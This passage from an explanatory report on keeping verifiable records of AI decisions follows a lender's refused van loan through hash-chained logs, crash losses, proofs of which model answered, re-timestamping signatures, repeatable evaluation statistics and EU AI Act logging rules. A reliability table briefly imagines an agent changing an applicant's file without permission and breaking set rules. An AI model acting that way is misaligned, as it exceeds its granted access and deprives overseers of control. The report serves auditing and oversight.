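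Anchors also expose a lender that keeps two versions of its log, one for the regulator and one for the court. Each version can be internally consistent, so the court can't detect the deception by checking its own version alone. It has to compare that version with a hash the lender published earlier.

An anchor cannot reveal a refusal that was never logged, because the refusal leaves no broken link and, if the log numbers entries as they arrive, no missing number. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) quotes a draft internet standard according to which "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record. To find such refusals, the lender would have to compare its log with an independent record, such as the credit bureau's list of enquiries or the post room's count of refusal letters.

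The courier could also hold some of this evidence. Beshane's software gives a signed receipt to the person or program that requests a decision, and the holder can later use it to demand the matching record. If the lender printed such a receipt on the refusal letter, the courier could prove that a record had existed even if the lender deleted it.

A chain also protects a false entry, such as a "refuse" that the lender's software filled in by default, from later alteration. Abak (2026), who proposes a format for this kind of evidence in *AIREP*, stresses that anyone with a valid signing key can sign a false report. The format keeps separate records of a decision, the instruction that followed, the action taken and its effect, so an entry showing that the model referred a file to an underwriter can't pass as evidence that an underwriter received it.

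A digital signature helps show who created a record. The signer signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under AIREP, a public key supplied with the record is not enough to prove authorship, because anyone can create a key and label it as the lender's. The verifier has to learn from a reliable source whose key it is. Even then, if five loan officers share an account, its signature doesn't show which of them confirmed the refusal.

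Tamper-evident storage can hinder legitimate deletion, because removing the courier's bank statements from a chain breaks it. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only hashes in the chain and encrypt the documents elsewhere, with a separate key for each event. An auditor investigating three events can receive just those three keys. To erase a document, the operator destroys the means of decrypting it. But the software calculates each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting the courier's key alone would not be enough. The lender would also have to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key. Whether privacy law accepts this as deletion depends on the jurisdiction.

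### Altering the logs

Several developers published measurements of tamper-evident logs for AI systems in 2026. They mostly tested their own prototypes on a single machine.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, tested 2,000 random alterations to logs, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events. The software detected all of them. Nakrani acknowledges that this follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the program has no obvious mistake. The simulated attacker did not recompute the chain after altering the log. Nakrani notes that someone who controlled the storage could do so, and leaves external anchoring to future work. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 for adding it to an unprotected list, and checking 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

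Bindschaedler and colleagues tested harder cases by altering a log of 10,000 invented agent actions at ten positions, including the end. A chain alone detected edits and deletions at every position except the last, where no later event could expose the change. Grouping events into Merkle trees and keeping the hashes of each group made those changes detectable too. Only an outside anchor exposed a second version of the log.

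The full system took about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for an ordinary log file. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in groups of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost blockchain network and nearly $6,900 on Ethereum's main network. They measured the work each transaction required but assumed the prices.

The tests also assumed one event per second, a rate at which a group of 100 fills in under two minutes. A lender with 100,000 applications a year receives one about every five minutes. If each application were one event, the group would take almost nine hours to fill, and an employee could rewrite that morning's refusals before the lender anchored them. The lender should therefore anchor at fixed times instead of waiting for a group to fill.

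### Crashing the system

Records also disappear by accident. A computer usually holds new data in memory for a moment before writing it to disk. If it gives the loan officer a decision and then crashes before the data is written, no record of that decision remains. Beshane argues that any design must either wait for the disk or risk losing the evidence.

In Beshane's test on one Apple computer, the software handled 27,193 requests per second when it didn't wait for the disk, and about 242 when it forced each record to disk first. The typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Each receipt states whether the software waited. This version replaced an earlier one that logged decisions in the background. Beshane had published performance figures for the earlier design that the released prototype did not reproduce.

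Beshane argued that crashes lose records. Shaw counted such losses in a test of Oathpost, a program that decides whether an AI agent may take each action it requests. Oathpost writes its decision to a hash chain before answering. If it can't write the record, it returns an error instead of a decision. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways, and repeated each fault five times. The test covered 155,946 requests over 70 runs, including runs without a fault. The program that sent the requests kept its own list of answers, which Shaw compared with the log.

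All 125,112 decisions that reached the requesting program were in the log exactly once. Shaw then changed a database setting so that Oathpost answered before the data was on disk, and crashed the database five more times. Seven decisions disappeared, at least one in each run. Every shortened chain still passed verification, so the losses were detectable only from the separate list of answers.

This control makes the main result more convincing, because it shows that Shaw's check could find missing records. But Shaw wrote both the system and the check, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test a power cut or a dishonest operator. Shaw also repeated each fault only five times, which is too few to establish how rare losses are.

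The faults also produced the opposite error. In 287 cases Oathpost recorded a decision but the requesting program received no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived too late for Oathpost's client software to use. A record of permission therefore doesn't prove that the action took place, just as the lender's record of a refusal doesn't prove that the courier received a letter.

Under light load, Oathpost spent about 45% of its time on each decision writing the record. One customer's log could sustain about 58 decisions per second with 99% of answers arriving within half a second, which is more than the van loan lender would need. Of the time each write blocked the next one, about a fifth was spent waiting for the disk, and most of the rest was spent communicating with the database and preparing the record.

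The more important drawback is that decisions stop when recording stops. Oathpost refused about 19% of the requests in Shaw's test, and nearly all of those refusals came while a fault was active. A lender can ask applicants to wait an hour, but a car has to keep steering even when its log is full, so its designers have to accept a possible gap in the evidence.

Oathpost's default setting also lets an agent act when no decision is available, leaving a marker that it did so, so Shaw's guarantee applies only to users who change that setting. Other tools are more permissive. According to Shaw, NovaFabric never delays the agent it is recording and drops events if its collector is unavailable. The developers of another system reported that their first background audit queue silently lost data in production.

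### Whether the named model wrote the answer

The lender's record names a model, but the lender copied that name from its own request or the provider's reply. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as using a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights less precisely, or returning a cached answer to a similar question. A signed receipt from the provider would not rule out these substitutions, since the provider is the one suspected of making them. It would still help the courier, who is more likely to suspect the lender of changing the answer afterwards.

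Trusted hardware is the fastest way to check. Part of the processor runs the model in isolation and signs a statement identifying the software it loaded. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites a computing load of 1.05 to 2.13 times the normal level, but those figures are for image-recognition networks that are tiny by today's standards. The customer has to trust the chip maker and its security, and Song notes that the method ties the provider to particular chips.

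The zero-knowledge proofs that Kroll and colleagues proposed for decision rules can also show which model wrote an answer, if the provider has published a commitment to its weights. They don't require trust in a chip maker. As *Sable* (2026) points out, anyone can check such a proof at any time without the weights. A proof from October 2025 would therefore remain useful after the provider retired the model.

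Producing a proof of a model's computation is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a time of just under 15 minutes for an earlier system, zkLLM, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate of about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each new token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. The fastest speed Xia and colleagues list is 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, but it comes from a vendor's blog post, and they warn that the systems' results are not directly comparable.

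Spending fifteen minutes on a proof would be reasonable for one disputed loan, but not for every answer a provider sends. But leading models are probably much larger, and most proof systems require a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, so the proof may cover a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the refusal.

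Methods that need less computation give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, while its own method needed about 6 milliseconds to record the calculation and far less to produce each proof. The method relies on an assumption about how neural networks behave instead of standard cryptographic assumptions. Song's prototype works with ordinary floating-point servers and checks a random sample of the calculation. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass.

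Recomputation is simpler. It works like an exact replay but allows for rounding differences between servers, and it takes roughly as much compute as one more run. It requires the weights, the complete prompt and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model does not have.

### Signatures that age

A signature made in 2025 may be weaker evidence in 2035 that a record is genuine. Signature schemes depend on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, but better computers or methods can make them easier. Anyone who works out the lender's private key can sign a forged record and date it October 2025, and checking the signature would no longer distinguish it from the real one.

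A stolen key causes the same problem sooner. If the lender revokes the key, AIREP no longer accepts its signatures as proof of authorship, even on records dated before the theft, because anyone with the key could have backdated them. The verifier therefore needs evidence of the date from someone other than the signer.

Re-timestamping can show that a signature was made before its scheme was broken. Suppose a time-stamping authority signed and dated the courier's record in October 2025 using scheme A. In 2027, while A is still secure, the authority stamps the record, the lender's signature and the old timestamp together using a newer scheme, B. In 2035 somebody breaks A. An expert can check the newer stamp to confirm that all three items existed in 2027, when nobody could forge signatures under A, so the original signature still counts as evidence. The lender can have them stamped again before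 B weakens.

The renewal has to happen before the old scheme fails, because a stamp from 2036 could just as easily cover a forgery made in 2035. Dave Bayer, Haber and Stornetta described this kind of renewal in 1993. They also used hash trees, so one new stamp on the root covers a million records. If the hash function is weakening, the lender has to hash all the original files again with a new one, which it can't do for files it has deleted.

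Lenders now have a reason to plan for weaknesses in the cryptography that signs their records. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses are mathematical, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public. The statement names no algorithms, so a lender can't tell whether the signatures on its 2025 records are affected. The US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

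Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to switch faster and to make sure they could easily replace one algorithm with another, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Newer schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. The attack did not affect any system in use.

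The lender can act before it knows which algorithms are weak. It can have the roots of its old logs stamped again now under a post-quantum standard, and store the name of the algorithm with every signature so that it can find the ones to renew. For extra protection, it can add a second stamp that relies on different mathematics. If the lender had also printed a root in a newspaper in October 2025, that copy would need no signature and would remain good evidence for as long as the hash function remained secure.

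## Evaluations that can be repeated

A sealed and time-stamped file can prove that the lender refused the courier on 1 October 2025 for certain stated reasons, but not that the system judged irregular incomes well, because a system that judged them badly could have produced the same file. To defend the refusal, the lender also has to show how often the system was right about similar applicants at the time.

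The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical guidance. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes evaluation results as time-bound, because a system's surroundings change and some systems keep learning after launch. A test of the lender's current system in December 2026 would therefore be weak evidence about the system that refused the courier.

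The language model's provider can't do all of this testing for the lender. NIST distinguishes verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of a particular use. The provider can verify that the model follows instructions, but it probably doesn't know that a lender is using it to judge couriers' bank statements.

The lender also has to decide what counts as a right answer. Repayments are a poor guide because applicants it refused never had a loan to repay. Suppose in September 2025 the lender took 500 old applications, had two underwriters agree on the proper decision for each, and found that the system matched 410 of those decisions, or 82%. That figure measures agreement with two underwriters, who may share a prejudice against irregular incomes.

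### What to keep from a test

Anyone repeating the September test would need the 500 applications, the underwriters' decisions, the prompt, the scoring code, the exact model version and the settings. The lender should also keep the model's raw outputs. If it later finds a mistake in the scoring code, it can rescore those outputs without rerunning the model, which the provider may have retired.

Raw outputs matter because they can show why a score changed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the test software from running it. Someone with only the two percentages would have concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse at programming.

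The first version of the same study reported that GPT-4 had almost stopped recognising prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime, which they could only notice because they could see the test items. If a model had only changed its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime", its score would have dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

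*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), adds the provider's name to the list of things to record. Two companies can serve the same model with different numerical precision or text length limits. If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should keep the grader's logs too. They should also label each run as debugging, development or the final test, because without those labels a lender could run its test ten times and file the best result.

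The guide warns against adjusting a prompt on the same cases used for the final score. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the cases for adjustments and keep 20–30% for the final test. If the lender had only 500 applications, that would leave 100 to 150 for the final test.

### Whether 79% is worse than 82%

In September 2026 the lender tests its current system on 500 newer applications and gets 79%. A regulator asks whether the system has got worse.

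Both scores depend partly on which applications happened to be in the sample. The standard error of the first score, its typical variation between samples, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 0.017.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 percentage points, so the plausible range is 78.6% to 85.4%. The second score's margin is about 3.6 points. The margin on the difference is √(3.4² + 3.6²), or about 4.9 points, so the observed 3-point drop is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of nearly 8 points to a rise of nearly 2. If the system had not changed, two samples would differ by 3 points or more about 23% of the time.

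The lender can't conclude that the system is stable either, because the samples were too small to detect a decline of this size reliably. Reducing the margin on the difference to 3 points would take about 1,340 applications in each sample.

A cheaper option is to run the current system on the original 500 applications and compare the results case by case. Suppose this also gives 79%, as follows:

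| | Right in 2026 | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right in 2025 | 385 | 25 |
| Wrong in 2025 | 10 | 80 |

Only the 35 cases in which the result changed help to show whether the system got better or worse. If b is the number that went from right to wrong and c the number that went the other way, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √(35 − 15²/500)/500 ≈ 0.012.

The margin is now about 2.3 points, so the plausible decline is between 0.7 and 5.3 points. This is decent evidence that the system got worse on applications like these, even though the two percentages are the same as before.

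Pairing is more sensitive because both versions are tested on the same difficult files. With separate samples, the 2026 batch might contain more applicants with complicated finances. The advantage shrinks if the two versions disagree often. If 65 cases had gone from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the net change would still be 15 cases, but the margin of error would be about 4.2 points and the lender could not be confident of a decline.

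The lender can only do this if it kept the result for each case in 2025. A report that gives only the 82% score can't be used for pairing.

The courier can learn little about irregular incomes from either comparison. If only 40 of the 500 applicants were self-employed and the system was right about 32 of them, its accuracy for that group would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A lender that expects to defend decisions about self-employed applicants should deliberately include more of them in its test.

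### Two meanings of accuracy

The 3.4-point margin applies if the lender wants to know the accuracy on all applications of this kind and treats the 500 as a sample of them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which introduces the report AI 800-3, calls this generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy, by contrast, is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. NIST warns that evaluators often report a single score without making clear which they mean.

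The difference can be large. Suppose the system always gets 400 of the 500 cases right, always gets 80 wrong, and is right half the time on the other 20. Its expected benchmark accuracy is 82%, and reruns on the same 500 cases would nearly always land within about 0.9 points of that, because only those 20 results can change. The lender would greatly overstate the uncertainty about accuracy on this test if it used 3.4 points, and would understate the uncertainty about accuracy on next year's applicants if it used 0.9.

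NIST also demonstrates a method called a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is. One simple version is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d,

where p is the chance of a right answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Statisticians treat the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. With an ability of 2, the chance of success is about 88% on a question of difficulty 0 and 62% on one of difficulty 1.5.

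NIST applied the method to results from 22 language models on three widely used benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower margins of error. The method requires more assumptions, but evaluators can test some of them against the data.

The method can also separate two kinds of variation that an average does not show. A group of models scored roughly 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table questions, the models answered the same question more consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic questions, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. If loan applications showed the first pattern, the lender could look for the type of file that the system gets wrong and send it straight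 to an underwriter. This would not work for the second pattern, because the errors would not be concentrated in a particular type of file.

For one of the benchmarks, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers thought a question was and how hard it was for the models. The lender's underwriters may be equally poor at guessing which applications will be hard for a language model.

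None of this corrects for a badly chosen sample. If the lender took its 500 applications from a year when it hardly lent to couriers, even the most sophisticated model would give a precise estimate for the wrong population.

### Planning and reporting a test

NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software scores without a person judging each answer. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the evaluation process into three stages.

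The first stage is to define the objective and select a benchmark. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also record whether the benchmark measures this directly or is only a proxy for it. For the lender, a published test of financial knowledge would be a proxy, because knowing what a cash-flow statement is does not guarantee a sensible decision about a courier's cash flow.

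The second stage is to design the procedure, write the code, run the test, track the results and look for bugs. NIST wants procedures that allow fair comparisons between models, resemble real use and limit costs. It treats whether to allow internet access as a particularly important choice, since a model that can go online may look up the answers.

The third stage is to analyse and report the results. NIST recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors, sharing the details of the test, and limiting claims to what the test covered. It asks evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items alongside the averages, which would let others make the paired comparison described above. It lists releasing transcripts, the full text of what the model received and produced, as an emerging practice.

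Under these recommendations, the lender could say that in September 2025 its system, with a stated prompt and settings, agreed with two underwriters on 82% of 500 past applications, give or take 3.4 points. It should not describe the system as "82% accurate". The longer description is clumsier, but an expert for the courier could check every part of it.

Automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with verifiable and stable answers. They work less well for subjective judgements or tasks involving a person, so they can't fully test the lender's process, which ends with a loan officer's confirmation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) presents a broader, four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already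 calls for. An assessment consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

The lender might use the 500 old applications for one event. For another, it might have loan officers handle invented applications in which the model's recommendation is sometimes wrong. Both events would produce data on how the process treats irregular incomes, but only the second would show whether officers catch the model's mistakes. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, advises compliance staff to ask what such an evaluation proved and what it left out, as well as whether the AI passed.

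This flexibility makes evaluations harder to repeat. Two lenders could both follow AI 200-2 and produce assessments that nobody can compare, because each chose its own objectives. The courier's lawyer would need to know why the lender chose those objectives and which ones it rejected.

NIST is still adding to its guidance. The centre that wrote AI 800-2 has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November it released another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. A separate NIST task group is to provide templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests.

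| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks for language models | First public draft, January 2026. Comments closed on 31 March, and the International Network's guide still linked to the draft in July |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical analysis of benchmark results | Published in February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | The TEVV-Athlon framework | First public draft, August 2026. Comments closed on 6 October |
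| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | First public draft, November 2026. Comments are open until 22 February 2027 |

### Accuracy without reliability

A system can score 82% and still treat the same applicant differently from one day to the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make reliability a separate goal of evaluation. It relies on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study by the same researchers that tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study covered more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task, and used twelve measures in four groups.

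| Property | What the researchers measured | What a failure might look like at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs gave the same outcome, took the same steps and used similar resources | The system refuses the courier on one run and refers the file on the next |
| Robustness | Whether the agent coped with software faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | A bank changes the layout of its statements and refusals rise |
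| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matched its results and separated successes from failures | The system is as confident about its mistakes as about its correct decisions |
| Safety | How often the agent broke set rules, and how much harm resulted | An agent changes the courier's file without permission |

Agents often produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Many handled technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but went wrong when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would fail, which is a serious weakness for a lender that relies on its system to pass difficult applications to a human.

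Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall score combining consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. A lender therefore can't assume an upgrade has made its decisions more consistent just because the provider reports higher accuracy. The researchers tested a limited set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. The study also predates the models of 2026, so it can't show whether the newest ones have the same weakness.

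Two agents with the same accuracy can need different treatment. Suppose each succeeds on 70% of tasks. One always fails the same 30 tasks out of 100, and the other has a 70% chance of success on each task. The first agent's owner can find those 30 tasks and give them to people. The second agent has only about a 17% chance of getting a given task right five times in a row, and its owner can't know in advance which run will fail.

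Draft AI 800-2 treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The disagreement is partly about what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose the lender has a budget for 2,500 runs, and its system gets 80% of applications right every time, 16% wrong every time, and gives inconsistent results on the other 4%. Running 2,500 applications once each would estimate its accuracy to within about 1.5 points. Running 500 applications five times each would estimate it to within about 3.3 points, hardly better than running those 500 once. But only the repeated runs would reveal which applications get inconsistent results, and a disputed refusal might be one of them. The lender could run most of its test cases once and a smaller group many times.

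Mistakes in the answer key can do more damage to measures of reliability than to accuracy. Researchers found grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. If the official answer was wrong, an agent that was confident and correct could lose marks and appear overconfident. When they used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

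They also had a language model check complete transcripts against a set of rules and quote the evidence for each violation. On τ-bench, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which final scores alone would not have revealed. They therefore want NIST to treat the release of transcripts as a precondition for judging whether agents are safe and follow the rules. A lender would have to remove applicants' details before releasing its transcripts, or use invented applications in the tests it intends to publish.

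### Tests that outsiders cannot see

Publishing a test helps outsiders repeat it, but developers may then train their next model on the questions, by accident or on purpose. That model can score well by memorizing the answers. This is one form of data leakage, in which a model has access during training or testing to information it would not have in real use.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who also worked on the reliability study, documented the wider problem in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). They compiled cases of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models lost their apparent advantage over a decades-old statistical method once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

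Repeating an evaluation, even many times, may not reveal leakage. If the lender's old files included notes, added after the original loan decisions, that accounts had gone to a debt collector, the scoring model could use those notes to "predict" which borrowers would default. Another team with the same files and code would get the same impressive result. To find the error, that team would have to check when each piece of information was added to the files.

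NIST began testing a different approach in July 2026 through its AI Technology Evaluation programme. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers submit models for NIST to test in a closed environment. The programme started with results from one model and three tests, which cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST hopes eventually to run hundreds of tests and to publish scores with measures of uncertainty.

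Keeping the data secret makes memorisation much harder and lets organisations contribute data they could never publish. But outsiders can't repeat the test or look for wrong answers in the key, as the Princeton researchers did with τ-bench. The public has to trust NIST and the organisation that supplied the data. NIST is a more credible judge than a company testing its own product, but it can still receive a faulty answer key. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar scores on new data, so a good result would not show that a model can assess a van loan.

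*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in proprietary benchmarks. Such an environment might allow a second evaluator to run a secret test without seeing the questions. But if the answer key were wrong, the second evaluator would reproduce the same error.

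The lender could split its test cases, using one part freely during development and keeping the other from the engineers and the provider. Before the final test, it could publish a hash of the held-back cases, the scoring code and the underwriters' decisions. If the courier sued, a court could let an independent expert examine all three under a confidentiality order, check them against the hash and rerun the test. The expert could also look for leaked information and wrong answers, which a public leaderboard with secret test cases would not allow. But once the lender had sent the held-back cases to a provider's model, it would have to rely on the provider's promise not to train on them.

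## What the law requires organisations to record and keep

An expert can rerun the lender's test only if the lender kept the test cases, and a court can examine the lender's refusal of the courier only if the lender kept the file. No single law requires an organisation to keep a complete decision record. AI laws mostly cover logs, while credit and employment laws mostly cover files about people, and supervisors' guidance mostly covers documents about models. These texts set out what organisations must keep, but they don't show whether organisations comply.

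### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring and assessing the creditworthiness of people rather than companies. The credit category applies whatever the loan is for, so it probably covers a self-employed courier. Some AI components also count as high-risk under the product laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices.

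Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it in use. Explaining a decision to the person affected is not one of these purposes, so a lender could probably comply by logging each request, error and change of version, without storing the prompt or the bank statements the model read.

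The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a railway station with a watch list. Logs for these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Someone the police wrongly stopped could use them to find out which image had matched and who had checked it. But the list includes inputs only if they led to a match, so nobody could use these required records to study the people the system missed. Article 12 has no such list for credit decisions, and it does not explicitly require a lender to log which officer confirmed a refusal.

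Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially data protection law, can change that period. The courier could argue that an appropriate period for a credit system must be long enough for refused applicants to complain. No court has had to decide this, because the duty does not apply yet.

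Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep the logs with the documents they hold under financial services law. If the courier's lender is a bank, banking rules may therefore require it to keep them for longer. An online lender outside those rules would have to keep them for at least six months.

The limit to logs "under their control" creates a gap. The language model company holds its own server logs, so the lender has no duty to keep them. Article 19 would bind that company only if it were the provider of a high-risk system, but it supplies just a component. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The courier's lender combined a scoring model, a search step and a rented language model into a credit system for its own use, so it is probably both the provider and the deployer.

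Article 18 also requires a lender in that position, as a provider, to keep certain documents available to the authorities for ten years. These include the technical documentation, the quality management documents and the provider's declaration that the system complies with the Act. The technical documentation must contain dated and signed test reports, so a report on the 500 old applications would belong there.

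The ten-year period for keeping documents starts when the system goes on the market or into service, not when it makes its last decision. If a lender launched a system in January 2028 and used it until December 2037, it could discard the documents a few weeks after refusing its last applicant. Until then, it would have to be able to show how it had designed the system, but not what the system had done in any case more than six months old.

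The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply. In 2026 the EU made breaches of this rule subject to fines. That gives a small lender a better argument when it asks a large AI company for help, though the two companies still have to negotiate what the help includes.

### Later dates and older systems

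None of these duties applied to the lender when it refused the courier. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The rules for AI in Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation did not change the wording of the articles on logs, retention and explanations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing the technical standards.

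The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems that predate December 2027 only if the systems undergo "significant changes in their designs" from that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The lender's 2025 system could therefore remain exempt for years. But the lender rents its language model, and providers often retire a version after a year or so. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, the exemption will soon end, so a lender that wanted to keep the exemption would presumably describe the replacement as routine maintenance.

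These rules largely don't apply to cars. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products covered by certain EU laws, including those on motor vehicles, and none of these articles is about logging. Vehicle regulations set the recording requirements for cars instead. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or prompting the driver to take over. The recorder must hold 2,500 entries, which the regulators treated as about six months of use. That would be too short for a case like the one against Tesla unless somebody copied the data soon after the crash.

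The Digital Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess whether it complies with the Act. This works much like a legal hold, but without a lawsuit. The power mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms, so it would not normally apply to the courier's lender. The AI Office has five years after an infringement to use its powers, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months, so the logs it needs may be gone unless it issues an order early.

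### What the logging standards add

Article 12 does not define an event, and standards bodies are drafting two documents to help companies decide what to log. *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC 24970) is an international standard. *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026) comes from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC and ties logging to the AI Act. Both are voluntary, but once the European Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the matching requirements of the Act.

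The November 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 groups the events that trigger logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring includes signs of bias, attacks and model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs). Human oversight covers people's interventions and audits.

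According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, much of the information to log concerns errors, including error codes, their severity, failed operations, repeated attempts and fallback steps. The log should also contain times, component names and, where privacy permits, user names. For the van loan, the entries on repeated attempts could show whether the lender's software had queried the model more than once, and those on fallback steps could show whether the software had filled in "refuse" by default. But if nothing went wrong, the log might contain little more than the time of the request and its outcome.

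The international draft includes a sample data structure but does not require its use, so an auditor may still have to convert between two lenders' log formats. Its introduction also acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This is realistic, but it means the records for the first loan applicants could be the least complete.

The European draft is meant to deal with this by requiring companies to keep reassessing which events they log. It also has clauses on events that may indicate hazards or substantial modifications, on protecting logs, and on each item in the Act's list for biometric identification. VDE reports that the draft distinguishes changes inside a system from changes around it. At the lender, refitting the scoring model would be an internal change, and a surge in self-employed applicants would be an external one.

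VDE's summary of the international draft adds little to the law on retention. According to the summary, companies need long-term storage only for logs they keep for regulatory or legal purposes. A lender looking for a specific retention period would have to consult the Act, which sets it at six months.

Neither standard is final. In June, Adam Leon Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that the European standard had entered its enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. DIN, the German standards body, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date for the European standard. Without further delays, lenders would have six months to adapt their systems before the first duties apply.

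### What the courier may ask to know

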